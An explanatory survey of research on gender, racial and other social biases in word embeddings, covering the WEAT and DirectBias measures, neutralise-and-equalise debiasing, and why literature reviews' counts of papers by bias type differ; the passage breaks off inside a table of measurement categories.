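# What research on bias in word embeddings has covered

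## What is a word embedding, and what counts as bias in one?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists. Engineers then use the lists in other programs, such as those that search the web or sort product reviews into positive and negative. Since 2016, computer scientists have published many papers showing that the lists reflect social stereotypes as well as ordinary meaning. In one widely used set of vectors, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". In another, first names common among white Americans are closer to pleasant words than first names common among Black Americans are. Much of this work builds on two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2017, that use "bias" in slightly different senses.

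### From text to vectors

The methods all rest on an old idea in linguistics, that you can learn much of a word's meaning from the words that appear near it. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, first gives every word a vector of arbitrary numbers. It then moves a window of a few words along the text, using the vector of the middle word to predict the words around it and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. A variant predicts the middle word from its neighbours. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors become more similar over billions of adjustments. GloVe, from Stanford University, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together and then fits vectors to the counts. A third method, fastText, builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it.

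Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear next to each other. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what they find unusual. A simple count of neighbouring words would therefore associate "nurse" more with men. But the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female", because training also uses the other words that appear near both "nurse" and words for women.

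To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the standard example, in which the difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" is roughly the same as the difference between "Paris" and "France".

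Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The vector for "man" has to cover the male person, the exclamation "oh man!" and the verb in "man the station". Contextual embeddings, which come from later language models such as BERT and GPT, change with the sentence. *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) explains that a mechanism called attention lets the vector for "programmer" draw more on relevant neighbours, such as "she" and "skilled", than on the other words in the sentence.

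This is better for most purposes, but it makes bias harder to measure because a word no longer has a single vector. A researcher can give the model the word alone or in a bland sentence such as "This is art", and then take the vector for the word or for the whole sentence. In one set of tests on GPT and BERT that Puttick and colleagues describe, sentences with some content ("The engineer is ...") gave larger bias scores than bland ones.

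### Analogies and the gender axis

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with static word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which represent each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. They kept 26,377 common lower-case terms and scaled every vector to length one. They remark that news prose might seem unlikely to be biased because many of its writers are professional journalists.

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" begins with analogy puzzles. Vector arithmetic completes "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". The second answer made the paper famous, but its appendix notes that the usual method for solving these puzzles cannot return a word from the question, so "computer programmer" was never a possible answer.

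The paper's systematic evidence comes from a different procedure, which fixes only the pair "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words x and y whose difference runs nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The score for a pair is cos(she − he, x − y), but it drops to zero if x and y lie more than one unit apart, which keeps the two words reasonably close in meaning. Ten US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 72 pairs, at least five of the ten rated the pair as appropriate to gender ("queen" and "king", "waitress" and "waiter"), and for 29 pairs, at least five rated it as stereotyped ("nurse" and "surgeon", "sewing" and "carpentry"). At least 49 pairs were neither, so the search also returns a good deal of noise.

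As a second line of evidence, the researchers measured how far each job title falls along the line running from "she" to "he", which is called its projection. The titles furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher. Ten workers also rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings correlated moderately with the projections (0.51). The projections correlated much more strongly with those from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages (0.81), so the pattern does not seem to be specific to one corpus or one program.

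A single pair of words gives an unreliable measure, so the researchers took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "Mary" and "John", and "daughter" and "son". They computed the difference vector for each pair, then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they named it the gender direction, g. This is the original bias axis, a direction that runs from words for one group to words for another and onto which a researcher can project any other word.

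With the axis in hand they defined a score, DirectBias. It needs a set N of words that ought to be neutral, and it averages how strongly those words lean along the axis:

DirectBias = mean over all w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the score is the average size of the lean, and at c = 0 any lean, however slight, counts in full. For 327 occupations with c = 1 the score was 0.08, which the researchers interpreted as a substantial gender component in many of the words. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is above chance, but the average combines a few strongly gendered titles with many that barely lean.

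DirectBias also does not capture associations between neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", though neither sport's name refers to a gender. To measure this indirect bias, the researchers removed the gender direction from both words' vectors and calculated how much their similarity fell. The similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" fell by 67%.

### Neutralise and equalise

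Debiasing means changing the training text, the training process or the finished vectors to reduce measured bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the finished vectors in two steps.

The first step, neutralising, takes each word that should carry no gender, subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g, and rescales the rest to length one. Afterwards "nurse" has a cosine of exactly zero with the gender direction. Someone has to decide which words may keep their gender. The researchers picked 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million terms, and treated the rest as neutral. They concede that the choice of words is subjective.

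The second step, equalising, takes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", gives both words their average vector in every respect except gender, and places them at equal distances on either side of the neutral point. "Babysit" is then equally close to both words. Equalising also removes some useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather" but not "grandmother" as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". A gentler variant balances removing bias against preserving the original similarities between words, but it removed less of the stereotyping.

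After the full debiasing procedure, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies stereotyped, down from 19%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ..." changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed, and the analogy test score was 57.0 both before and after. The improvement is partly a result of the test's design, since the analogies are based on the same axis that the procedure removes. Later researchers found that much of the bias remains elsewhere in the vectors.

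### A psychological test for vectors

The second founding paper approached the question through psychology. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people associate the ideas, including associations about race or gender that they would not admit to.

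Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured associations between words by cosine similarity instead of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. They used pretrained GloVe vectors, learned from 840 billion words of web text, and took their word lists from the psychological studies, which left them little room to pick words that would strengthen the result. They dropped some African American names that were too rare in the corpus and removed an equal number of European American names at random.

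Every association tested had the same direction as in people. An effect size here is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
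| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| The same, with names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | none | 1.50 |
| The same, with shorter attribute lists | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | none | 1.28 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
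| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

In the hiring study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. Caliskan and colleagues had no IAT results for those names to compare against, so they just tested how strongly the names were associated with pleasantness in the word vectors.

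The table's effect sizes for careers, 1.81 for GloVe and 0.72 for people, do not show that GloVe is more sexist than people. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the paper, explains that the IAT measures variation among people, whereas the "subjects" of WEAT are words. The vectors give something like the average association of everyone who wrote the text and do not show how the writers differed. The draft also notes that a WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2.0.

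### The arithmetic, with four occupations

WEAT starts from a score for a single word w. With A and B as the two attribute sets:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A positive score means that w leans toward A. The effect size then compares the target sets X and Y:

effect size = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

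An invented two-dimensional embedding shows how this works. Let A contain only "he", at (1, 0), and B only "she", at (0, 1). Let X be "engineer" and "pilot", and Y be "nurse" and "librarian". All the vectors have length one, so each cosine is a dot product. The last column gives the cosine with the bias axis g, which is the vector from "she" to "he", (1, −1), scaled to length one.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s | Cosine with g |
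|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| pilot | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 | +0.48 |
| nurse | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| librarian | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 | −0.48 |

The mean of s is 0.44 for X and −0.44 for Y, a gap of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so the effect size is 1.76.

To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, WEAT divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than the original one. Four target words can be divided in only six ways, which is far too few to rule out chance, while two sets of eight words can be redivided in 12,870 ways.

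DirectBias for the same four occupations is 0.31, the average of the last column with the signs removed. Neutralising "engineer" subtracts its component along g, which moves it from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.70, 0.70), and then stretches the result back to length one, giving (0.71, 0.71), halfway between "he" and "she". "Pilot" moves to (0.62, 0.62) and is then stretched to the same point. All four jobs end up there because this example has only two dimensions. In a real embedding, the other 299 dimensions keep them apart.

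### Stereotype or departure from neutrality

The last column of the table is the s column divided by the square root of two, because comparing cosines and projecting onto an axis are algebraically similar, as Rozado (2020) notes in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*. The two founding papers therefore measure nearly the same thing for a single word, but they differ in how they combine the scores of several words.

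Suppose the vectors of the two X words were swapped with those of the two Y words, so that "nurse" and "librarian" leaned toward "he" and "engineer" and "pilot" toward "she". The WEAT effect size would flip to −1.76, but DirectBias would stay at 0.31. Puttick and colleagues point out that, under WEAT, an embedding is biased if it contains a harmful stereotype, and the sign of the score shows whether the association runs in the stereotyped direction. Under DirectBias, any departure from neutrality raises the score, even one that contradicts the stereotypes.

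Each view requires researchers to make a judgment before they measure bias. To use WEAT, they must choose a stereotype and word lists to represent it, so the test misses associations nobody thought to check. DirectBias doesn't require a stereotype, but it does require a list of words that should be neutral. Both methods also depend on seed words, which represent a group or an attribute and are hard to choose well.

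A WEAT score is relative in two ways, since it compares two sets of target words by how much more strongly each is associated with one set of attribute words than with another. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) broke down the original tests and found that old people's names, like young people's, are associated more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. The age test's effect size of 1.21 reflects only that this association is stronger for young people's names. In the test of instruments and weapons, which has a similar effect size of 1.53, weapons are associated more with unpleasant words. The two scores alone don't show this difference, so a reader could wrongly conclude from the age test that the embedding associates old people with unpleasantness.

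Dividing by the standard deviation can also mislead. If all four s scores in the invented example were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.76, while DirectBias would fall to 0.03. A large WEAT effect size thus means that the two sets separate cleanly, which they can do even when every word's s score is tiny.

Neither measure shows whether an association is false or merely unwelcome. Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupation words for their closeness to female terms and found a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each job, according to US labour statistics for 2015. So some of the associations WEAT detects accurately reflect who does what work. Their definitions allow for this. They use "bias" for any prior information, "stereotyped" for the kind that comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harm, and "prejudiced" for actions taken on that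 basis. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that an association between programming and men might be a useful statistic in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because a system that uses the statistic may widen the gap it describes. Neutrality seems the better default for a hiring tool, but it would remove the evidence a historian needs when using vectors to study old newspapers.

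### Two kinds of harm

Calling a vector biased suggests that it harms someone, and researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use a taxonomy from 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others. Allocational harm occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists forms of representational harm that Crawford named, including stereotyping, under-representation and denigration.

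A stereotyped word vector is most directly a matter of representation. It can affect allocation through the systems that use it, which the founding papers illustrate with hypothetical cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking the web pages of two computer science students, identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, John's page ranks higher. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a crude program that scores film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. It would give a sentence a lower score for containing an African American name. Both cases are plausible, but neither is a measurement of a system in use.

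Blodgett and colleagues found this pattern especially common in papers on embeddings. Researchers measure stereotypes in the vectors and justify the work by distant effects, typically on résumé screening, that they do not measure. Blodgett and colleagues object that this treats stereotyping as important only if it eventually keeps someone from getting a job. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) similarly argues that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones but can also do damage in their own right, for instance when a stereotype serves to justify oppression.

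WEAT and DirectBias are intrinsic measures, which use only the vectors. Extrinsic measures use results from a task that relies on the vectors, and they come closer to measuring allocation. Early research gave little evidence that high intrinsic scores predict bias in such tasks. Wolfe and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. They also cite Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, who argued in 2023 that there are sociological reasons to expect intrinsic and extrinsic bias to be independent.

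## How many papers study each type of bias?

Gender is by far the most common subject of this research. At least five reviews have counted papers by bias type, meaning the human attribute the bias concerns, and gender came first in all five. Its share of the papers was 42% in one review and 97% in another, because the reviewers searched different literatures and counted different things.

All five reviews worked in roughly the same way. The reviewers searched databases for certain words, removed the papers that didn't meet their criteria and sorted the rest by subject. The papers they kept are called the review corpus.

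### Papers on word embeddings

The earliest count dates from 26 April 2019, when Rozado searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, the preprint server arXiv and the computer science bibliography dblp for "word embeddings bias" and "word vectors bias". He kept 28 papers whose abstracts clearly dealt with bias in word embeddings, then checked their abstracts and introductions for the types of bias they mentioned. Gender appeared in 26 papers (93%) and race or ethnicity in 15 (54%). About 10%, or roughly three papers, mentioned types such as age or religion, and none mentioned political or sexual orientation. Of the 26 papers that mentioned gender, 19 described a bias against women, and none considered that the vectors might be biased against men. Rozado used these gaps to justify testing for other types of bias himself.

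The percentages count papers that mention a type of bias, even if they don't study it. By 2019, a paper on almost any kind of bias in word vectors was likely to cite the "computer programmer" and "homemaker" analogy in its introduction, and that alone would have put it among the 26 counted for gender. A paper could likewise be counted for race just for citing the WEAT result on African American names, the other standard example. So 93% and 54% are best read as upper limits on the shares of papers that studied gender and race. The corpus is also so small that one paper can change a percentage by almost four points.

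Three years later, Wang and Huh-Yoo used a stricter rule in *Validity Examinations of Social Bias Measurements and Mitigations in Word Embeddings*, a research poster from Drexel University. On 7 April 2022 they searched arXiv and Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for abstracts that contained "word embedding" or "word vector" together with "bias", "debias", "fairness" or "stereotype". After removing duplicates, they had 268 papers. They kept 48 after excluding 137 that were not about English word embeddings, 17 that were not about social fairness, 3 that introduced no measurement or evaluation, and 63 that included no method for reducing bias.

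Of the 48 papers, 36 (75%) dealt only with gender. Eight covered several types of bias, such as gender, race and religion. Two were about names, one was about politics and one was about religion, and none was about race alone.

The poster puts each paper in one category, so its counts for gender and race may leave out some of the eight mixed papers. If all eight included gender, then 44 of the 48 papers (92%) studied it at least in part, almost the same share as Rozado found. At most ten papers (21%) studied race, and that assumes all eight mixed papers covered it and both papers on names were really about ethnicity.

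The rule about reducing bias removed 63 of the 111 papers that had passed every other test, so the poster describes research on debiasing and covers little of the research on measurement. The paper that introduced WEAT would fail this rule, because Caliskan and colleagues measured associations without trying to remove them. Debiasing papers may well focus on gender more than measurement papers do, because the best-known debiasing method starts from word pairs such as "she" and "he".

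### Counts that include language models

The other three reviews either cover static embeddings alongside newer language models or barely cover static embeddings. Puttick and colleagues looked for papers published from 2016 onward that covered at least one language besides English. They built their search around 51 languages with official status in European countries. They searched the IEEE and ACM digital libraries, the ACL Anthology (the main archive of papers on language technology), and the first ten pages of Google Scholar results. They also checked the works that the selected papers cited.

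At least two authors independently judged each title and abstract, and at least three, from different disciplines, read each of the 35 remaining papers in full. They then dropped three more, which left 32.

Gender appears in 31 of the 32 papers. It is the main focus of 25 (78%), and the other six mention it as a possible source of bias. The review's table gives a count of eight papers for race, but both the list in that row and the review's text give nine. Five papers appear under ethnicity, four of which are also among those nine, so ten papers (31%) deal with race or ethnicity. The table also gives four papers each for religion and sexual orientation, three each for disability and socioeconomic class, and two for age.

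Much of the variety in that table comes from two 2022 papers, one by Fort and colleagues and one by Névéol and colleagues, which appear in every row. Without them, age would have no papers, and disability and socioeconomic class would each have the same single paper. A count of two or three can therefore reflect broad surveys of stereotypes rather than dedicated studies of age or disability.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) has the largest corpus. They searched the ACL Anthology and three conferences (NeurIPS on machine learning, and FAccT and AIES on the social effects of computing) for "bias", "fair" and "fairness", then added papers through citations. They considered papers released before 1 January 2024, left out work on speech, and narrowed 308 candidates to 273. The corpus includes early work on static embeddings, such as the two founding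 papers, but their table does not split most bias types by kind of model.

The review reports 114 papers on gender, 36 on race, 24 on ethnicity, 18 on nationality, 12 on sexual orientation, 11 on disability, 9 on age, 6 on politics, 5 on physical appearance and 4 on socioeconomic status. Its table has no row for religion, but at least some of the work on religion seems to be counted under ethnicity, where the review cites a 2021 paper by Abid and colleagues on bias against Muslims.

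Ghosh and Wilson made the most recent of the five counts in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (2025). In January 2025 they collected papers published since 2014 from the ACL Anthology, FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. Their query required a term such as "AI" or "large language model" along with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". It did not include "word embedding", so it could have missed papers that described their subject only in those words. The corpus also includes papers on systems that have little to do with word vectors, such as image generators.

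Ghosh and Wilson screened 727 abstracts in all and kept 189 papers. Google Scholar returned 3,980 matches for NeurIPS and 3,350 for AAAI, but they screened only the first 250 of each, so which papers they saw from those two conferences depended on how Google Scholar ranked the results.

Of these papers, 151 (79.9%) study gender bias. Among them, 58 study gender alone, 34 combine it with race or ethnicity, and 59 combine it with other attributes. Race or ethnicity is studied in 57 papers (30.2%), age in 39, religion in 36 and nationality in 25. The gender counts add up to the total, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how many recent papers fail to define "bias", with 94 out of 155 in the abstract and 74 out of 136 in the introduction.

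### The five counts in one table

All percentages below are shares of the papers in the corpus, so some differ from those in the reviews. A dash means the review gives no separate figure.

| | Rozado | Wang and Huh-Yoo | Puttick and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Ghosh and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Word embeddings | Debiasing of English word embeddings | Non-English embeddings and language models | Language models, including early embeddings | AI systems and language models |
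| Papers up to | April 2019 | April 2022 | 2023 | End of 2023 | January 2025 |
| Size of corpus | 28 | 48 | 32 | 273 | 189 |
| Gender | 26 (93%) | 36 (75%) | 31 (97%) | 114 (42%) | 151 (80%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 15 (54%) | 0 | 10 (31%) | Race 36 (13%), ethnicity 24 (9%) | 57 (30%) |
| Religion | About 3, with age | 1 (2%) | 4 (13%) | – | 36 (19%) |
| Age | About 3, with religion | 0 | 2 (6%) | 9 (3%) | 39 (21%) |
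| Nationality | – | 0 | – | 18 (7%) | 25 (13%) |
| Sexual orientation | 0 | 0 | 4 (13%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Disability | – | 0 | 3 (9%) | 11 (4%) | – |
| Socioeconomic status | – | 0 | 3 (9%) | 4 (1%) | – |
| Politics | 0 | 1 (2%) | – | 6 (2%) | – |
| Physical appearance | – | 0 | 2 (6%) | 5 (2%) | – |
| Names | – | 2 (4%) | – | – | – |
| Several types together | – | 8 (17%) | – | – | – |

The Wang and Huh-Yoo column counts only papers on a single type of bias, so a type with a zero may still be covered in the eight mixed papers. In the other columns, a paper can appear in more than one row.

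### Why the percentages are not comparable

The reviewers used different rules, which alone can produce swings as large as those in the gender row. These swings are therefore not good evidence that interest in gender fell, rose, collapsed and then recovered.

Imagine ten papers. Five test for gender bias only, three test for gender and race, one tests for race only and one for religion only. All ten introductions mention gender, and six mention race. The same ten papers then give very different results:

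| Counting rule | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention in the introduction | 10 of 10 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Every type the paper tests | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| One category per paper, with a separate one for mixed papers | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Share of all entries | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

Rozado used the first rule, Ghosh and Wilson used something close to the second, and Wang and Huh-Yoo used the third. Puttick and colleagues' rule falls between the first two, since the 31 papers they count under gender include six that only mention it.

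The best-known figure, 48% for gender, appears to be gender's share of the entries in Gupta and colleagues' table, not of the papers they surveyed. They write that gender is the subject of nearly half of the surveyed papers, but 114 out of 273 papers is 42%. The table's ten rows add up to 239 entries, and 114 out of 239 is 48%. The printed percentages also add up to exactly 100, as shares of a single total should.

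Which of the two figures is better depends on the question. The table's 239 entries can come from at most 239 papers, so at least 34 of the 273 papers are not in it. They may deal with bias in general, or with a type that has no row. Leaving them out is reasonable if you want to know how attention is divided among the listed types. Even then, 48% is exact only if every paper in the table appears once, which is doubtful because the text cites a paper by Nangia and colleagues under race, age and sexual orientation. If some papers appear more than once, the table covers fewer than 239 papers, and the share of them that study gender is above 48%.

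Later writers have repeated the number without these details. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which introduces a test of implicit bias in language models, cites the survey for the claim that roughly half of all bias research focuses on gender. But the number is a share of the entries in one table, which were drawn mainly from an archive and three conferences.

The last two columns differ widely, at 42% and 80%, even though both reviews searched the ACL Anthology, NeurIPS and FAccT and have end dates about a year apart. Much of the gap probably comes from how many types the reviewers recorded for each paper. Gupta and colleagues have 239 entries for 273 papers, or 0.9 per paper. The five types that Ghosh and Wilson report add up to 308 entries for 189 papers, or 1.6 per paper. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Tan and Celis, for instance, as work on racial bias, while Ghosh and Wilson cite it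 as work on gender and race together.

The selection rules probably contributed too. Ghosh and Wilson kept only papers about human identity or some other slant in content, such as political bias. A search for "fair" and "fairness" finds more general work on fairness, which enlarges the corpus without adding to the count in any row.

A fairer comparison uses the number of papers that study only gender, which Wang and Huh-Yoo report, as do Ghosh and Wilson. Such papers make up 75% of the papers on debiasing English word embeddings and 31% of the papers on AI systems. If papers on more than one attribute are also counted, the shares are at most 92% and 80%. This suggests that the broader and more recent research still usually includes gender but more often studies other attributes alongside it. The two sets of papers differ in subject as well as date, so the comparison can't show how much of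 the difference is due to time.

### What the searches missed

None of these corpora is close to complete. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) covers 304 papers on gender bias alone, more than Gupta and colleagues found on all types of bias by the end of 2023. The two surveys used different rules, but the gap is large enough to show that the 114 papers counted on gender are only those that one search found. The true number is certainly higher, and the counts in at least some of the smaller rows must also be too low.

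The searches probably missed papers on some types of bias more often than others, which would skew the shares. Rozado, Wang and Huh-Yoo, Gupta and colleagues, and Ghosh and Wilson all searched for "bias" and a few related terms, but none searched for "discrimination", "prejudice" or "racism". A sociologist who uses word vectors to trace racism in old newspapers might never write "bias" in an abstract. It is hard to say how many such papers exist, but they would probably add more to the row for race than to the row for gender.

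Following citations could instead overstate the share of papers on gender bias. Papers on gender bias tend to cite other papers on gender bias, so a reviewer who starts with a corpus dominated by gender and adds the works it cites will probably find more papers on gender. Puttick and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both added papers this way.

The five counts also overlap. Papers by Bartl and colleagues and by Ahn and Oh, for example, appear in both of those reviews. Agreement between reviews that share papers is weaker evidence than agreement between reviews of separate samples.

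### What holds up anyway

Gender remains the most studied type of bias despite all of these problems. Even in the review where gender has the lowest share, 114 papers study it, compared with 78 entries for race, ethnicity and nationality combined. Missing papers could change this ranking only if the searches had overlooked work on race far more often than work on gender.

Race or ethnicity comes second to gender in all four reviews that give it a separate figure. Comparing the two counts directly avoids having to choose a total to divide by. The ratio of gender papers to race or ethnicity papers is 1.7 in Rozado's count, 1.9 in Gupta and colleagues' (or more, if some papers appear under both race and ethnicity), 2.6 in Ghosh and Wilson's and 3.1 in Puttick and colleagues'. Rozado's ratio is the least informative because it compares mentions. Two or three to one seems a fair summary for research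 that includes language models. There is less evidence for static embeddings alone. The Drexel poster implies a ratio of more than four to one, even on the reading that gives race the most papers, but it covers only papers on debiasing.

The reviews disagree on which type of bias is third most studied. Gupta and colleagues place nationality third, Ghosh and Wilson place age third, and Puttick and colleagues have religion and sexual orientation tied. Many of these counts are in single figures, so moving two or three papers to another category would change the order. The order also depends on which categories a review uses, since a table with no row for religion leaves it out of the ranking. We can conclude that each of these types has received far less study than gender, but not that age has received more than religion or disability less than sexual orientation.

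Age and religion have larger shares in the most recent count, at 21% and 19%, than in the other counts, where each is 13% or less. This may be partly because researchers increasingly use large test sets that cover many attributes at once. Gupta and colleagues mention one from 2022 that covers about a dozen. A paper that uses such a test set counts toward age even if its authors had no particular interest in age. Similarly, the only two papers counted under age in the non-English review were broad ones.

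### A count from 2026

The newest figures are for benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items that researchers use to compare models. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in seven language models, counts eight published benchmarks for gender, four for religion, and one each for caste, language and geography. Gender leads again, but with only twice as many benchmarks as religion, whereas Ghosh and Wilson found about four times as many papers on gender as on religion. Counts of benchmarks and papers measure different kinds of attention, since hundreds of papers can use the same benchmark.

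The study also found that all seven models gave more stereotyped answers on bias types with one or two benchmarks than on types with four or more. It rightly does not conclude that neglect by researchers leaves stereotypes in place by depriving developers of tests that would reveal them. Training text that comes mostly from Western countries could explain both the stereotypes about caste and the shortage of caste benchmarks.

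## How do reviewers sort the papers?

Counting papers by bias type shows which groups they are about, but not what the researchers did or why. Reviewers have therefore also sorted papers by task, aim, the harm that worries the researchers, the method of measuring bias, and the legal ground of discrimination. The field looks quite different under each scheme, and a paper that fits one can be missing from another.

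### By task and by harm

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched the ACL Anthology for papers released before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness", then checked which papers these cited and which papers cited them.

When the reviewers sorted the papers by task, embeddings came first with 54 papers (37%). Coreference resolution (working out whom or what a pronoun refers to) had 20, hate-speech detection had 17, language modelling and dialogue combined also had 17, sentiment analysis had 15, and machine translation had 8. A paper counts toward each task in which its authors looked for bias. If they debiased word vectors and only checked that a sentiment program still worked, the paper counts only toward embeddings.

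The list shows how central word embeddings were in 2020, but it includes a component alongside finished applications. People use translation programs directly but encounter embeddings only inside other software. Readers can learn little about who might be harmed from the fact that 54 papers deal with embeddings.

Blodgett and colleagues therefore also sorted the papers by harm, once by the harm each paper gives as its motivation and once by the harm its technique measures or reduces. A paper can appear in several rows.

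| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | 20 | 20 |

"Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and features of language typical of certain social groups. "Other representational harm" includes demeaning language and differences in how well systems work for different groups.

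The first row shows the survey's best-known result. Thirty papers cite allocational harm, meaning unfair access to jobs, credit and the like, as a reason for the research, but only four have a technique that deals with it. The mismatch is larger than it looks, because only two papers are in both groups, according to the survey's appendix. These are De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) and Romanov and colleagues (2019). The other two papers with a technique gave only vague motivations. Six of the 30 are surveys or frameworks, which might not be expected to offer a technique, but 22 of the other 24 measure something other than the allocational harm they cite.

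The count of papers with vague motivations, 23, is probably too low. Blodgett and colleagues left ten entries in a competition on gendered pronouns out of this count because competition entries rarely discuss motives. Including them could have raised it to 33.

This scheme depends on what authors write about their work, so it partly measures how they write introductions. A single sentence can change a paper's category. Blodgett and colleagues moved one paper on dialogue systems from "vague" to "questionable correlations" because of a remark outside the paragraph they quote. They don't report how often independent coders agreed. A few such decisions couldn't close the gap between 30 and 4, but they could easily account for the smaller differences in the table.

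### By aim

Gupta and colleagues divided their 273 papers into work on types of bias, on measuring bias and on debiasing. They split measurement into four kinds: comparing distances between vectors, training a small classifier on a model's inner representations, comparing a system's performance across groups, and giving a model prompts and examining its answers. They split debiasing by whether it happens during the main training, during fine-tuning (a shorter round of training for a particular purpose), or when the finished model is in use.

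This scheme is the most practical for someone looking for a method, and it makes changes in technique easy to follow, but it doesn't record why anyone wanted to measure or remove the bias. The three areas also overlap, since measuring bias means measuring some type of it. The appendix lists only 34 papers under gender, although the survey's table counts 114. Presumably most of the others appear only under their methods, so a reader who used the appendix as a bibliography on gender would miss them.

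### By how bias becomes a number

Wang and Huh-Yoo asked what each of their 48 debiasing papers treats as the absence of bias. Their poster has eleven categories, which reduce to these:

| What the measure uses | Papers |
|---|---|
| Linear projection onto a bias axis | 12 |
| Equal distances between words | 11 |
| Lists or definitions of biased and appropriate words | 10 |
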